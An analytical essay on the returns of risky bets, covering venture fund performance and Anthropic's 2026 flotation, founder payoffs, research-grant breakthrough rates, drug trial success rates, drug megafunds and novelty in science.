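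Many investors consider a venture fund successful if it ranks in the top 25%. Walker (2026), in *Most Venture Funds Will Underperform Public Markets*, finds that the lowest-ranked fund in that group has exceeded 3x, counting both cash and paper gains, only among funds that started in 2017, and only for a few quarters. Walker takes 3x after fees as the usual target and asks whether it should be 4x if funds now need 15 years to return the money. The right target depends on how long investors wait and what the public market earns in that time. At 15% a year, roughly the S&P 500's return over the past decade, money triples in just under eight years. At 10%, it takes about eleven and a half years to triple and fourteen and a half to quadruple.

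### Paper gains and cash

All the annual returns above combine cash that funds have paid out with the managers' estimates of what their remaining companies are worth. At the end of 2025, only about 6% of the value of American venture funds was in publicly traded companies. The rest was in private companies, which are usually valued based on their latest funding round.

The two measures diverged in 2025. Sample and colleagues report that venture funds returned 21.1%, their best year since 2021, and ended the year with assets worth $764 billion. The funds called $61 billion from their investors and paid out $42 billion, about 5.5% of those assets. Despite the reported gain, investors as a group therefore put in $19 billion more than they got back. 2021 was the last year in which funds paid out more than they called.

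An industry that keeps starting new funds will collect a lot of money from investors before it can return any, so this pattern doesn't prove that the investments were bad. But the largest gains were also the ones tested least by cash payouts. Funds that started in 2023 gained 50.5% in 2025, mostly from technology companies, while 92% of the cash returned to investors came from funds that started in 2022 or earlier.

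Axios reports that for every starting year since 2015, the median American fund has paid out less cash than its investors put in. This is normal for the youngest funds, but those from 2015 have had ten years to pay out. For funds started in the decade before 2015, the median cash multiple averaged 1.52x. (The match with the fee example is a coincidence.) The median did not reach 2x for any starting year back to 2000.

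Airtable, which makes software for building databases, is an example of a paper gain that disappeared. Investors valued it at $11.7 billion in 2021. *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the software company Bending Spoons bought it in 2026 for $1.28 billion in cash, 89% less. A fund that invested early may still have made a profit, but at the peak it would have valued its stake at about nine times the sale price in reports to its own investors.

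Garfinkle also quotes Emily Zheng, a PitchBook analyst, who says that without the few giant stock market flotations, the value of exits in 2026 is still as low as it has been every year since the pandemic. An exit is a sale or flotation that lets a fund turn its shares into cash.

### One very large winner

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had the largest flotation of 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more. Terrats, who runs a company that sells software to venture firms, names Spark Capital, Factorial Funds, Sound Ventures and Menlo Ventures.

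Four is a small number for a company with over 400 venture backers, a PitchBook count cited in *Anthropic is now AI's bellwether* (Garfinkle, 2026). The investor Anjney Midha said that more than 20 firms had rejected Anthropic's early pitch, according to *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The first backers came largely from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round in 2021. Some of the highest multiples therefore probably went to individuals rather than venture funds.

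Most of the money arrived much later. The next table compares Anthropic's valuation in each of four funding rounds with its value at the offering price, which was roughly $1.5 trillion including shares promised to employees and others. The amounts and valuations for the rounds come from KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*.

| Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Highest possible multiple at the offering price |
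|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 24x |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 8.2x |
| Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | 3.9x |
| Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | 1.6x |

The true multiples are lower, because each round created new shares, which reduced earlier investors' percentage stakes. Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion by September 2026, $95 billion of it in the last two rounds. So roughly 70% of the money could have at most quadrupled by the flotation. For a Series H investor to make 10 times their money, Anthropic would need to be worth at least $9.65 trillion.

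Later investments also lower the multiple on a firm's whole stake. Sound Ventures invested $35 million in Anthropic in 2023 and about $400 million afterwards, and its overall multiple is 16x based on the figures in *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake* (John, 2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners led the Series E round but is not among the four firms that Terrats names, probably because it invested again at three times the price.

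A late investor in a huge company can earn a very large profit on an ordinary multiple. Iconiq, which began investing in Anthropic in 2025, put in more than $6 billion for a stake worth over $26 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. That is a little over 4x, compared with Sequoia's 320x on Google, but Iconiq's paper gain of about $20 billion is five times what Sequoia made, and it took less than two years.

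*Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that, at the offering price, Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic shares and Bessemer held about $10 billion. In April 2024, Bessemer had warned its investors that they could lose everything they put into Anthropic. Together with Iconiq and Sound, these firms held about $93 billion, which equals 12% of the value of all the American venture funds in Cambridge's database at the end of 2025 and is more than twice what those funds paid out that year. One company can therefore raise the pooled return noticeably while the median fund gains nothing from it.

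Even these gains were mostly unrealized. The shares fell below $83 within a week and then rose to $123.20 by 4 December. At that price Menlo's stake would have been worth about $37 billion, or $12 billion more than at the offering.

### What founders get

Each of Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth about $20 billion after the company went public. Founders usually get far less, according to *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010), which studied American startups that had raised venture capital over about 20 years. Founders received an average of $5.8 million in cash when their company went public or was sold, but almost three-quarters received nothing and a few received more than $1 billion.

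Founders receive no payout more often than their investors lose money, partly because of how venture contracts divide the proceeds. Investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything. If investors have put $20 million into a company that sells for $15 million, they take all of it and recover 75% of their money, while the founder gets nothing. The founder has usually also worked for years at a below-market salary.

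A gamble that pays an average of $5.8 million is worth far less than that to someone who can take it only once. Economists measure its value to that person with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum the person would value as much as the gamble. One standard assumption about caution is that having wealth w gives a benefit of −1/w, so each doubling of wealth adds half as much benefit as the one before.

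Take a founder with $500,000 in savings, and simplify the payoffs to a 75% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of $23.2 million, which averages $5.8 million. In millions of dollars, the expected benefit is

0.75 × (−1/0.5) + 0.25 × (−1/23.7) = −1.51.

Guaranteed wealth of $662,000 would give her the same benefit, so the gamble is worth only $162,000 to her. If she gave up $40,000 a year in salary for five years to take it, she would have been better off in the job. A founder who already had $50 million would value the same gamble at about $4.3 million.

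Using actual payoffs and accounting for lost salary, Hall and Woodward find that a founder with normal risk aversion would value the prospect at only slightly more than zero at the company's launch. The founders they studied had all raised venture capital, which most people who start a company never do, so a typical founder's prospects may well be different.

People might still reasonably start companies if they are less cautious than this, have savings, or enjoy the work. Some may overestimate their chances. Payoff data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

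### What independent inventors get

Independent inventors usually develop their ideas without backing from a venture firm or an employer. Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, examined 1,091 inventions that people had submitted to a Canadian programme for evaluation. The inventions entered the sample before anyone knew how they would turn out, so it includes the failures.

Only 7% to 9% of the inventions reached the market. Of the 75 in the sample that did, 60% lost money, so even their median return was negative. About 30 of the 1,091 inventions in the sample, fewer than 3%, made a profit. Six earned returns of more than 1,400%.

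Someone who had paid for all 1,091 inventions would have earned 11.4% a year before tax. Åstebro notes that this is more than safe investments paid, but less than the long-run return on high-risk shares or early-stage venture funds. The return was therefore too low to justify the risk, and nearly all of the inventors lost money.

One in every 182 inventions was among the six best. By the formula for portfolio size, an investor would need to back 126 inventions to have an even chance of owning one that good, and few inventors could develop that many in a lifetime.

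### Why investors and founders can disagree about the same bet

Diversification means spreading money over many bets so that gains on some offset losses on others. Suppose that 100 founders with the payoffs in the example above agreed to share everything equally. If their companies succeeded or failed independently, each founder would almost certainly receive between $3 million and $9 million. The companies would be no better than before, but the cautious founder with $500,000 in savings would value her share at about $5.6 million, compared with $162,000 for her own company alone.

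A pension fund with money in many venture funds is in roughly this position. It can mostly ignore the risk that a particular startup fails, but it can't escape the risk that startups fall with the stock market. This is why Brown and his colleagues adjusted venture returns for beta and not for the failure rate of single companies. The founder bears both risks, and investors usually want her to, because a founder who had sold most of her shares would have less reason to make the company succeed.

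The difference matters when someone offers to buy the company. In a hypothetical startup, the founder and a venture fund each own 30%, with ordinary shares, and a buyer offers $50 million. If they refuse, the company has a 10% chance of being worth $1 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value is $100 million. The fund can take $15 million now or an expected $30 million later, and because it has many similar investments, it should refuse the offer. The founder has the same choice, but with $500,000 in savings and the same degree of caution as before, she would value the gamble at about $55,000. She should accept the $15 million, even if she and the fund agree on every probability.

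## How often does high-risk research succeed?

Expert panels rated 20% of a large sample of European research grants as breakthroughs. Evaluators of an American programme for untested ideas judged that more than 10% of its projects produced transformative results. About 8% of drugs that enter human trials win approval. The drug figure is the most reliable of the three because regulators decide each case and commercial databases record the failures. Funders of basic research usually appoint their own judges, and each programme defines success differently.

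### Breakthroughs as experts judge them

From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme called Small Grants for Exploratory Research. For most of that time, NSF staff could give a scientist up to $200,000 for an untested idea without consulting outside reviewers. They made 4,972 awards worth $284 million, an average of about $57,000. NSF then hired the research non-profit SRI International to find out what the grants had achieved.

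*Evaluating transformative research programmes* reports the results of the evaluation that Wagner and Alexander led between 2007 and 2009. They had expected about 10% of the projects to have significant results and 1% to have spectacular ones, but they concluded that more than 10% had been spectacular, meaning they opened whole new fields. In one case, researchers used a grant in the 1990s to test whether a tiny hole in a membrane could detect DNA and measure its length. Nobody had yet proposed in a refereed journal using such holes to sequence DNA, and the work became the basis of a new sequencing method.

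The 10% figure is a rough estimate. The team surveyed more than 4,000 grant holders, 80% of whom replied, and also used comments from NSF staff to identify important projects. It then checked some of these projects, mostly older ones, against citation records and other documents. Grant holders have reasons to rate their own work highly, and the article doesn't give the count behind the figure or the cut-off used. The total may also include indirect successes. For example, one researcher did little with his first findings on computing with DNA, but they inspired other scientists to build a field around it.

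The European Research Council (ERC), which gives scientists grants that typically last five years, has a better-documented record. Its report *The ERC pioneering years* (2024) covers a random sample of about 40% of the projects it funded between 2007 and 2013. Panels of three or four scientists graded each project two years after it ended, and nobody could grade a project they had helped to select. To count as a breakthrough, a project had to be "revolutionary work" that created a new paradigm, quickly changed an accepted one, or produced findings or tools that swept through a field.

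The table shows the grades from each year's evaluation up to 2020 (European Research Council, 2021) and the pooled result for all evaluations to 2022. Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Year of evaluation | Breakthrough | Major advance | Incremental | No appreciable contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 22% | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| 2016 | 25% | 48% | 26% | 1% |
| 2017 | 19% | 60% | 20% | 2% |
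| 2018 | 16% | 59% | 25% | 0% |
| 2019 | 18% | 62% | 18% | 3% |
| 2020 | 18% | 64% | 18% | 1% |
| **All, 2015–2022** | **20%** | **58%** | **20%** | **2%** |

The yearly differences in the breakthrough rate may be largely due to chance. The 2020 evaluation covered 225 projects, and in a sample of that size, a true rate of 20% would often produce a measured rate anywhere between 15% and 25%.

It is harder to believe that a fifth of the projects met the definition. The ERC funded about 900 projects in 2013, so a 20% rate implies about 180 revolutions from a single year's grants. The panels may have graded projects against one another and given the best ones the top grade, whether or not they were revolutionary. This would also explain why the share of breakthroughs stayed roughly constant while the number of grants tripled. The ERC instead takes the constant share as a sign that a larger budget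 would buy proportionally more breakthroughs.

The panels also judged about 65% of the projects to have been high-risk and high-gain, and 83% of the breakthroughs came from that group. This means about a quarter of these projects were breakthroughs, compared with about a tenth of the others. However, the panels already knew the results when they judged the risk, and a project that changed its field may look riskier in retrospect than it did at the start.

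### Failures as researchers report them

The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme gives grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years and tells applicants that failure is acceptable. By 2025 it had received 1,135 applications and funded 107 of them. The fund hired the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate the programme. The evaluation included a survey asking grant holders whether they had had a failure, such as a main approach or hypothesis that the data did not support (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026, *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*). Of the 56 who answered, 21% said yes, 34% said no and 45% said their project was still running.

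The evaluators put the failure rate at about one-fifth, and Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* puts it at around a quarter. Both figures are too low if they count unfinished projects as non-failures. Among finished projects, about 12 of 31 failed, or 39%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 24% to 56%.

Nearly two-thirds of the grant holders to whom the question applied said that their project had produced valuable insights even when the original hypothesis was wrong. One called the project "a learning success but not a publishing success", because the method had improved but was still not good enough to answer the question. Another admitted to having been wrong about nearly everything in the proposal, but the research gave surprising results that took the field in an unexpected direction.

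The evaluators don't give a breakthrough rate, and they say few of the projects can yet be called groundbreaking. In the most striking result they describe, switching off one gene raised the survival of mice with cerebral malaria from 0% to 100%. This may not lead to a treatment for people.

They also count follow-on funding, which is money that a project later attracts from other sources. An online reporting system listed €47.5 million of it, almost three times the programme's cost of €16.3 million. In a survey, the 12 respondents who had secured follow-on funding reported a little over €6.2 million in total, but the survey did not reach every grant holder. The evaluators think the online system may include large shared grants that are only partly linked to the original project, so the threefold ratio may be too high.

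### Patents, companies and follow-on money

Follow-on funding is also the main measure of success at the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which has funded risky energy technology for the US Department of Energy since 2009. By March 2026 it had given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, according to AAU (2026), an association of research universities that campaigns for such funding. The projects had attracted nearly $15.2 billion of private investment and led to 1,240 patents, 468 technology licences, 173 companies and 36 exits. Grist, citing a 2026 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, puts additional funding at more than $20 billion and patents at more than 1,400.

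These totals work out to about one company for every ten projects and one exit for every 47, but these ratios aren't success rates, partly because some projects never aimed to start a company. An earlier count in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Advanced Research Projects Agency* is more useful because it covers the projects that attracted private money. Of more than 800 projects, 145 (at most 18%) did so, raising $2.9 billion, an average of $20 million each. The later totals are much larger, but a few very successful companies could account for most of the growth.

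Follow-on funding is also a further cost that other investors have agreed to pay, not a return, and it shows only that they were hopeful. Fervo, a geothermal energy company that ARPA-E supported as early as 2019, went public in 2026. Natron Energy, which had an ARPA-E grant to develop sodium-ion batteries, announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024, failed to find investors for it and closed in 2025. Private money in a company like Natron counts as follow-on funding even if the investors lose all of it.

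Measuring what the grants achieved requires knowing how similar companies did without them. *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups from ARPA-E's first group of awards in 2010 with other clean-technology startups. The comparison group was 1,262 companies of the same age, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*. The study covered patents, whether each company had been bought, gone public or survived until 2019, and how much venture capital it had raised by 2017.

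The ARPA-E startups had a strong advantage in patents over every comparison group. They also did better in business than startups that ARPA-E had rejected, but not significantly better than other clean-technology startups. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that ARPA-E had not fully solved the problem of the "valley of death", the stage at which a technology works but is not yet ready for ordinary investors.

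The funded companies' advantage over rejected applicants is weak evidence that the grants helped. ARPA-E tries to choose the best applicants, so the companies it chose should do better even if the money makes no difference. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) summarises the National Academies' main finding, that companies with an award later gained more patents and follow-on funding than companies that applied and did not get one. This comparison has the same problem.

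The lack of a clear advantage over other startups isn't strong evidence against ARPA-E either. If about 4% of venture deals return ten times the money, as in the Correlation Ventures data, a group of 25 companies will contain one such winner on average. ARPA-E could have doubled the chance of a very large success without this study detecting it.

### Why do the programmes report so few failures?

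In the ERC's evaluation, only 2% of the projects made no appreciable contribution. Sobkowicz (2026) argues in *Below the Surface* that such numbers reflect shared incentives. Sobkowicz, a researcher at Poland's National Centre for Nuclear Research, asked funding agencies how many of their projects had failed to deliver the breakthroughs they promised. The usual answers were "none" and "we do not provide such information". Once a project is funded, the scientist wants the next grant, the university wants the credit and the agency wants to show that it spent public money well, so nobody gains by reporting a failure. These incentives are real, although the answers he reports come from one scientist's experience and not a survey.

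Conflicts of interest also affect outside evaluations, which the funder usually pays for. ARPA-E paid for the National Academies' review of its work. The National Academies (2026) disclosed that one committee member advised a firm that invests in clean energy companies, some of which have ARPA-E funding, and that another supervised staff with current ARPA-E funding. The National Academies judged both conflicts unavoidable because they couldn't find equally qualified people without conflicts. The committee still recommended that ARPA-E do more to publicise what it learns from projects that miss their milestones.

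The success rates of some programmes, such as NIH's Pioneer Awards, are unknown. Stephan and Franzoni found that evaluations of NIH's high-risk awards had mostly examined how NIH chooses projects rather than what the projects achieved.

Generous grading is part of the explanation, but some projects in "high-risk" programmes also aren't very risky. The ERC's own panels considered only about two-thirds of its projects high-risk. In the NSF programme, only a quarter of the grant holders surveyed said a major reason for applying was that ordinary reviewers would find their idea too risky, new, controversial or contrary to accepted thinking. NSF allowed its staff to spend up to 5% of their funds on exploratory grants, but a 2001 review found they had spent about 0.6%.

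Wagner and Alexander conclude from the high success rate and low spending that NSF's staff remained averse to risk. They compare their figure of more than 10% with one from a 2007 National Academies report, which suggested that about 3% of research projects would have transformative results. But the low spending shows that staff made few such grants, which doesn't mean the grants they made were safe. The high success rate might also mean that staff picked projects well, or that SRI counted successes generously.

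Useful by-products explain much of the rest. The Austrian programme's 39% and the ERC's 2% measure different things. An Austrian project failed if its main approach did not work, while an ERC project received the lowest grade only if it contributed nothing appreciable. A project's main approach can easily fail while the project still contributes something, as happened with IceCube's misplaced instrument. The ERC's panels noted that in some of the weaker projects the central hypothesis had failed and the team had achieved only its secondary aims. Such a project could still earn an "incremental" grade.

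Apart from general underperformance, the ERC's panels most often blamed weak results on overambition, such as a team too small for the work or a plan with too many goals. Other scientists settled for the easier parts of their proposals. Some panel members thought the original reviewers should have noticed that a hypothesis was weak. So even a real failure doesn't prove that a project was a bold bet, because it may have been poorly planned.

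This is a problem for the Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research*, which argues, by analogy with venture capital, that a true high-risk programme should require most of its projects to fail. A programme with almost no failures is probably avoiding risk or grading leniently. But a funder could meet a failure quota by backing bad ideas, and if successes are equally valuable, a programme in which half the projects succeed is better than one in which a tenth do. None of these evaluations estimates how much the successes were worth, so their success rates can't show whether the programmes repaid their cost.

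### Drug development, phase by phase

Drug development has the best-measured success rates of any high-risk research, because databases track drugs from their first human trial and so include the failures. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, usually in a small group of people. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests it in a much larger group, often against a placebo or an existing treatment. If the results are good, the company asks a regulator to approve the drug.

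The trade association BIO and two data companies, Informa Pharma Intelligence and QLS Advisors, analysed 9,704 drug programmes in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). The table shows the share that passed each stage and how many of 1,000 new drugs would remain after each one.

| Stage | Share that passes | Drugs left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 520 |
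| Phase II | 28.9% | 150 |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 87 |
| Regulator's decision | 90.6% | 79 |

The overall rate is the product of the four:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079, or 7.9%.

The rates can be multiplied even though a drug's results in different phases are related, because each rate covers only drugs that passed the earlier stages. However, a drug takes about ten years to get from phase I to approval, so most of the drugs in phase III during this period had started well before those in phase I. The 7.9% is therefore an estimated chance of approval for a new drug facing the same odds at every stage, not the share approved from a single group of drugs tracked from phase I.

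Most drugs fail before phase III, the largest trials. Of the 1,000 drugs, 480 stop in phase I and another 370 in phase II, while regulators reject only about eight. A company that sees poor phase II results can avoid paying for phase III, so the average failure costs much less than a success.

A programme counts as a failure if the company abandons it for any reason, including a shortage of money. A drug tested against two diseases counts as two programmes, so it can succeed against one and fail against the other. The figures leave out ideas that failed in the laboratory or in animals, so a promising molecule that hasn't reached human trials has a less than 7.9% chance of success.

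The success rate also depends on the reference class. In the same data, the chance of approval from phase I was 23.9% for drugs against blood disorders, 5.3% for cancer drugs and 3.6% for urology drugs. The method also affects the estimate. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) found an overall rate of 13.8% for 2000 to 2015. When a drug had reached a late phase but the database had no record of an earlier one, they assumed that it had passed the earlier phase. This is reasonable because such drugs must usually have passed it, but each assumed pass adds a success to the count.

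Approval is also not the same as a profit, because a drug can work and still sell too little to repay its cost.

### One long shot or 150

Even if drugs repay their cost on average, a single project is a very risky investment. Fernandez, Stein and Lo (2012) proposed in *Commercializing biomedical research through securitization techniques* that a "megafund" pay for many projects at once and raise most of its money by selling bonds and shares to large investors.

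Their example is a drug project that costs $200 million, takes ten years and has a 5% chance of success. A successful drug earns $2 billion a year for ten years. Discounted at 10% a year, those profits are worth $12.3 billion when the drug reaches the market. The expected payoff is 0.05 × $12.3 billion = $615 million, about three times the cost. This is a return of 11.9% a year over the ten years of development, but an investor in one project has a 95% chance of losing everything.

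If a fund pays $30 billion for 150 such projects, and each succeeds or fails independently, the expected return is still 11.9% a year, and the fund can expect 7.5 successes. The standard deviation of the annual return falls by a factor of √150, or about 12, from 423% to 35%. The chance of no successes is 0.95¹⁵⁰, or 0.05%, and the chance of exactly one is 150 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁴⁹, or 0.36%. The chance of at least two is therefore 99.6%.

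The fund could raise $15 billion, half of what it needs, by selling bonds at 5% interest. Two successful drugs would be worth $24.6 billion in year ten, enough to repay the bonds in full. Since the chance of fewer than two successes is only 0.4%, many pension funds and insurers that would never buy a share in one drug project could buy these bonds.

The fund as a whole needs three successes to recover its $30 billion, and the chance of getting fewer is 1.8%. To earn 10% a year it needs seven, and it has a 37% chance of falling short. Spreading the money over many projects nearly removes the risk of losing money overall, but a disappointing return is still quite likely.

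All of this assumes that the projects are independent, but drug projects often share a theory about what causes a disease. Suppose all 150 drugs rest on one theory, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each drug has a 9% chance of success if the theory is right and a 1% chance if it is wrong. The average chance is still 5%, so the fund can still expect 7.5 successes. The correlation between any two projects is only about 0.03, so an investor who compared them in pairs would hardly notice it.

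| | One project | 150 independent projects | 150 projects that share a theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return per year | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| At least two successes | – | 99.6% | 72% |
| Chance of losing money | 95% | 1.8% | 40% |
| Chance of earning less than 10% a year | 95% | 37% | 51% |

The bondholders now have a 28% chance of not getting all their money back, compared with 0.4% before. Adding more drugs based on the same theory would help them much less than adding drugs based on different theories. Some risks would remain even with different theories. For example, a new law that halved drug prices would make every success worth about half as much.

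Adding projects also doesn't raise a fund's expected return. If the chance of success were 4% instead of 5%, the expected return would fall to 9.4% a year, and at 3% to 6.3%, whether the fund held one project or 150. Fernandez, Stein and Lo also ran a more realistic simulation based on the history of cancer drugs from 1990 to 2011. Simulated funds of $5 billion to $15 billion earned their shareholders an average of 8.9% to 11.4% a year and their bondholders 5% to 8%. Venture firms usually want more than that, so the proposal depends on finding investors who will accept a lower return in exchange for less risk.

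## Does risky research achieve more than safe research?

Scientists with the freedom to take risks seem to write more highly cited papers than similar scientists on ordinary grants, and published papers that combine ideas in unusual ways are more often major successes. But most of this evidence concerns freedom or novelty rather than risk itself. Hardly any studies follow risky and safe projects from the start, count the failures in both groups and put a value on the results.

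### Freedom to fail

To judge the ERC's 20% breakthrough rate, we need to know how often the same scientists would have made breakthroughs on ordinary grants. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) makes a similar comparison for American life scientists. Some held appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity that funds people rather than projects, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its investigators change direction. The others relied on NIH grants, which had shorter review cycles, specified in advance what the scientist would deliver and were hard to renew after a failure.

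HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so comparing them with average grant holders would overstate the program's effect. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those whose records resembled the HHMI investigators'. They looked at how each group's output changed after the appointments, which cancels out any constant difference in talent between the groups.

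Appointment as an HHMI investigator raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also raised the number of flops by 35%. A flop was a paper with fewer citations, adjusted for its age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment.

The extra flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they look. If the total number of papers rises by 39% and the number of flops by 35%, the share of papers that flop hardly changes (1.35 / 1.39 ≈ 0.97). With a 96% rise in top 1% papers, their share grows by a factor of about 1.4 (1.96 / 1.39). So the scientists may just have written more papers, with a higher proportion of very good ones. These figures leave out projects that never led to a paper. The HHMI investigators' research also changed direction, apparently towards new lines of inquiry, which is better evidence of bolder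 choices.

An HHMI appointment also brings prestige and generous funding, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of tolerating failure. HHMI's selectors may also have spotted scientists who were about to do their best work, so some successes attributed to the appointment might have happened without it. The blog Nintil says the effect may be too good to be true. It also doubts that a programme for a narrow elite could expand much, and reports that Azoulay is also unsure.

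Early-career scientists who won ERC grants became more likely to do risky research than those who applied and failed, according to a study by Veugelers and colleagues described in *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025). The study found no evidence of this effect among senior scientists.

### Unusual combinations

Citation studies cover far more scientists, but they compare finished papers by novelty, not projects by risk. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) examined 17.9 million papers from all scientific fields. They treated each journal as a body of knowledge and looked at which journals each paper cited together.

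For every pair of journals, they compared how often papers cited both with the number expected by chance. Suppose chance would produce 100 joint citations, with a standard deviation of 10. If the actual number is 150, the pair's score is (150 − 100) / 10 = +5, so the combination is conventional. If it is 70, the score is −3, and the combination is unusual. A paper that cites 20 journals contains 190 pairs. The median of their scores measures how conventional the paper is overall. The 10th percentile, the score that only a tenth of the pairs fall below, measures how unusual its oddest combinations are.

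The papers with the greatest impact were mostly very conventional but contained a few unusual combinations. Papers of this type were twice as likely as usual to be highly cited. Ke and colleagues found the same relationship in a different database of almost 38 million papers, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one database.

This result supports adding something unusual to otherwise ordinary work, but it doesn't show that crazy ideas do better. A doubled success rate can also still be low. If 5% of all papers count as highly cited, about 10% of the mixed papers do.

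Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), as summarised by Ke and colleagues, used a stricter measure of novelty. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that were less closely related. Highly novel papers did not get significantly more citations in the first few years, but they were more likely to become highly cited in the long run. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and their citations were harder to predict. Early evaluations, such as the ERC's after two years, can therefore undervalue novel papers.

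Results can be more variable without being better on average. Ke and colleagues also describe Fleming's 2001 study of patents, in which patents that combined technologies in new ways received fewer citations on average than those with familiar combinations, but their citation counts varied more. Suppose, for example, that every ordinary patent gets 10 citations, while of 100 novel patents, 90 get 2 citations each and 10 get 60 each. The best novel patents get six times as many citations as an ordinary one, but the novel group averages only 7.8.

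Which group is the better investment depends on how a patent's value rises with its citations. If value is proportional to citations, a funder should prefer the ordinary patents. If a patent with 60 citations is worth much more than six patents with 10 each, the novel group may well be better.

### Projects that never became papers

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) asked whether unusual research benefits the scientist who does it. They represented biomedical chemistry as a network, with links between chemicals that researchers had already connected. They called a paper conservative if it explored known links and innovative if it added a new chemical or link.

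Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans found that innovative papers were more likely to have a high impact, but concluded that the extra reward did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. After examining prizewinners, they suggested that scientists who take such risks are occasionally gambling on an extraordinary success. A risk that isn't worthwhile for the scientist can still be worthwhile for society, or for a funder with many projects.

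The next table uses invented numbers to show how unpublished failures can reverse a comparison.

| | 100 safe projects | 100 novel projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that lead to a paper | 90 | 40 |
| Share of those papers that are highly cited | 5% | 10% |
| Highly cited papers | 4.5 | 4 |

A funder would get slightly fewer successes from the novel projects than from the others, even though published novel papers would be twice as likely to succeed as other published papers. The two groups would produce the same number of successes if 45 of the novel projects led to a paper.

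All the citation studies above start with published papers, so they measure the extra reward of novelty much better than the extra risk. A paper can also report only the successful part of a project that mostly failed.

One partial solution is to measure novelty in the proposal, before anyone knows how the project will turn out. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 8,715 education projects that NSF funded between 1990 and 2020. It measures how far the text of each proposal differed from those of earlier projects in the same NSF division, and links the awards to 84,519 papers by the lead scientists. To estimate the effect of funding, it compares scientists who had received their first award with others who would receive one later.

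Scientists published more after an NSF award, but their papers were not cited more on average. The novelty of the proposal was only weakly and inconsistently linked to later results. This doesn't support the idea that novel projects do better, though the sample leaves out every proposal that NSF rejected, and education research may differ from other fields.

Citations are also a particularly poor measure of value in education. Thousands of teachers might adopt a better way to teach algebra that hardly any researchers cite. In other fields, a paper can attract citations because it is useful, because it is wrong in an interesting way, or because many people work on the same topic. Patent citations are somewhat closer to practical use, and Azoulay and Greenblatt found that, among renewed NIH grants, patents more often cited papers from the riskier ones. Even so, they had to assume that riskier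 science tends to be more important, because there is little evidence on the question.

### Open competitions at the US Air Force

Evidence from the US Air Force is closer to an experiment. The Air Force pays small companies to develop technology through the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR). Traditionally it has told them in great detail what it wants. One competition, for example, asked for an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might need.

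It had reason to try something new. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the largest American defence contractors produced about 15% more patents, weighted by later citations, than similar firms in 1976, but 15% to 40% fewer by 2019. Some smaller companies had also become known as "SBIR mills" because they kept winning awards but rarely produced technology that anyone used.

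*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing companies that narrowly won an SBIR award with companies that narrowly lost. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the awards went down the ranking as far as the budget allowed. Companies just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally good, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before.

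The table shows how much winning an open award raised a company's chance of each outcome by early 2023.

| Outcome | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A military contract outside SBIR | 11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 12 |
| A patent | 8.9 |
| A highly original patent, which draws on an unusually wide range of fields | 7 |

Awards on set topics did not improve any of these outcomes, although they were worth about $150,000 each, compared with $50,000 for the open ones. They may have raised a company's chance of winning another SBIR award, which the Air Force was trying to avoid.

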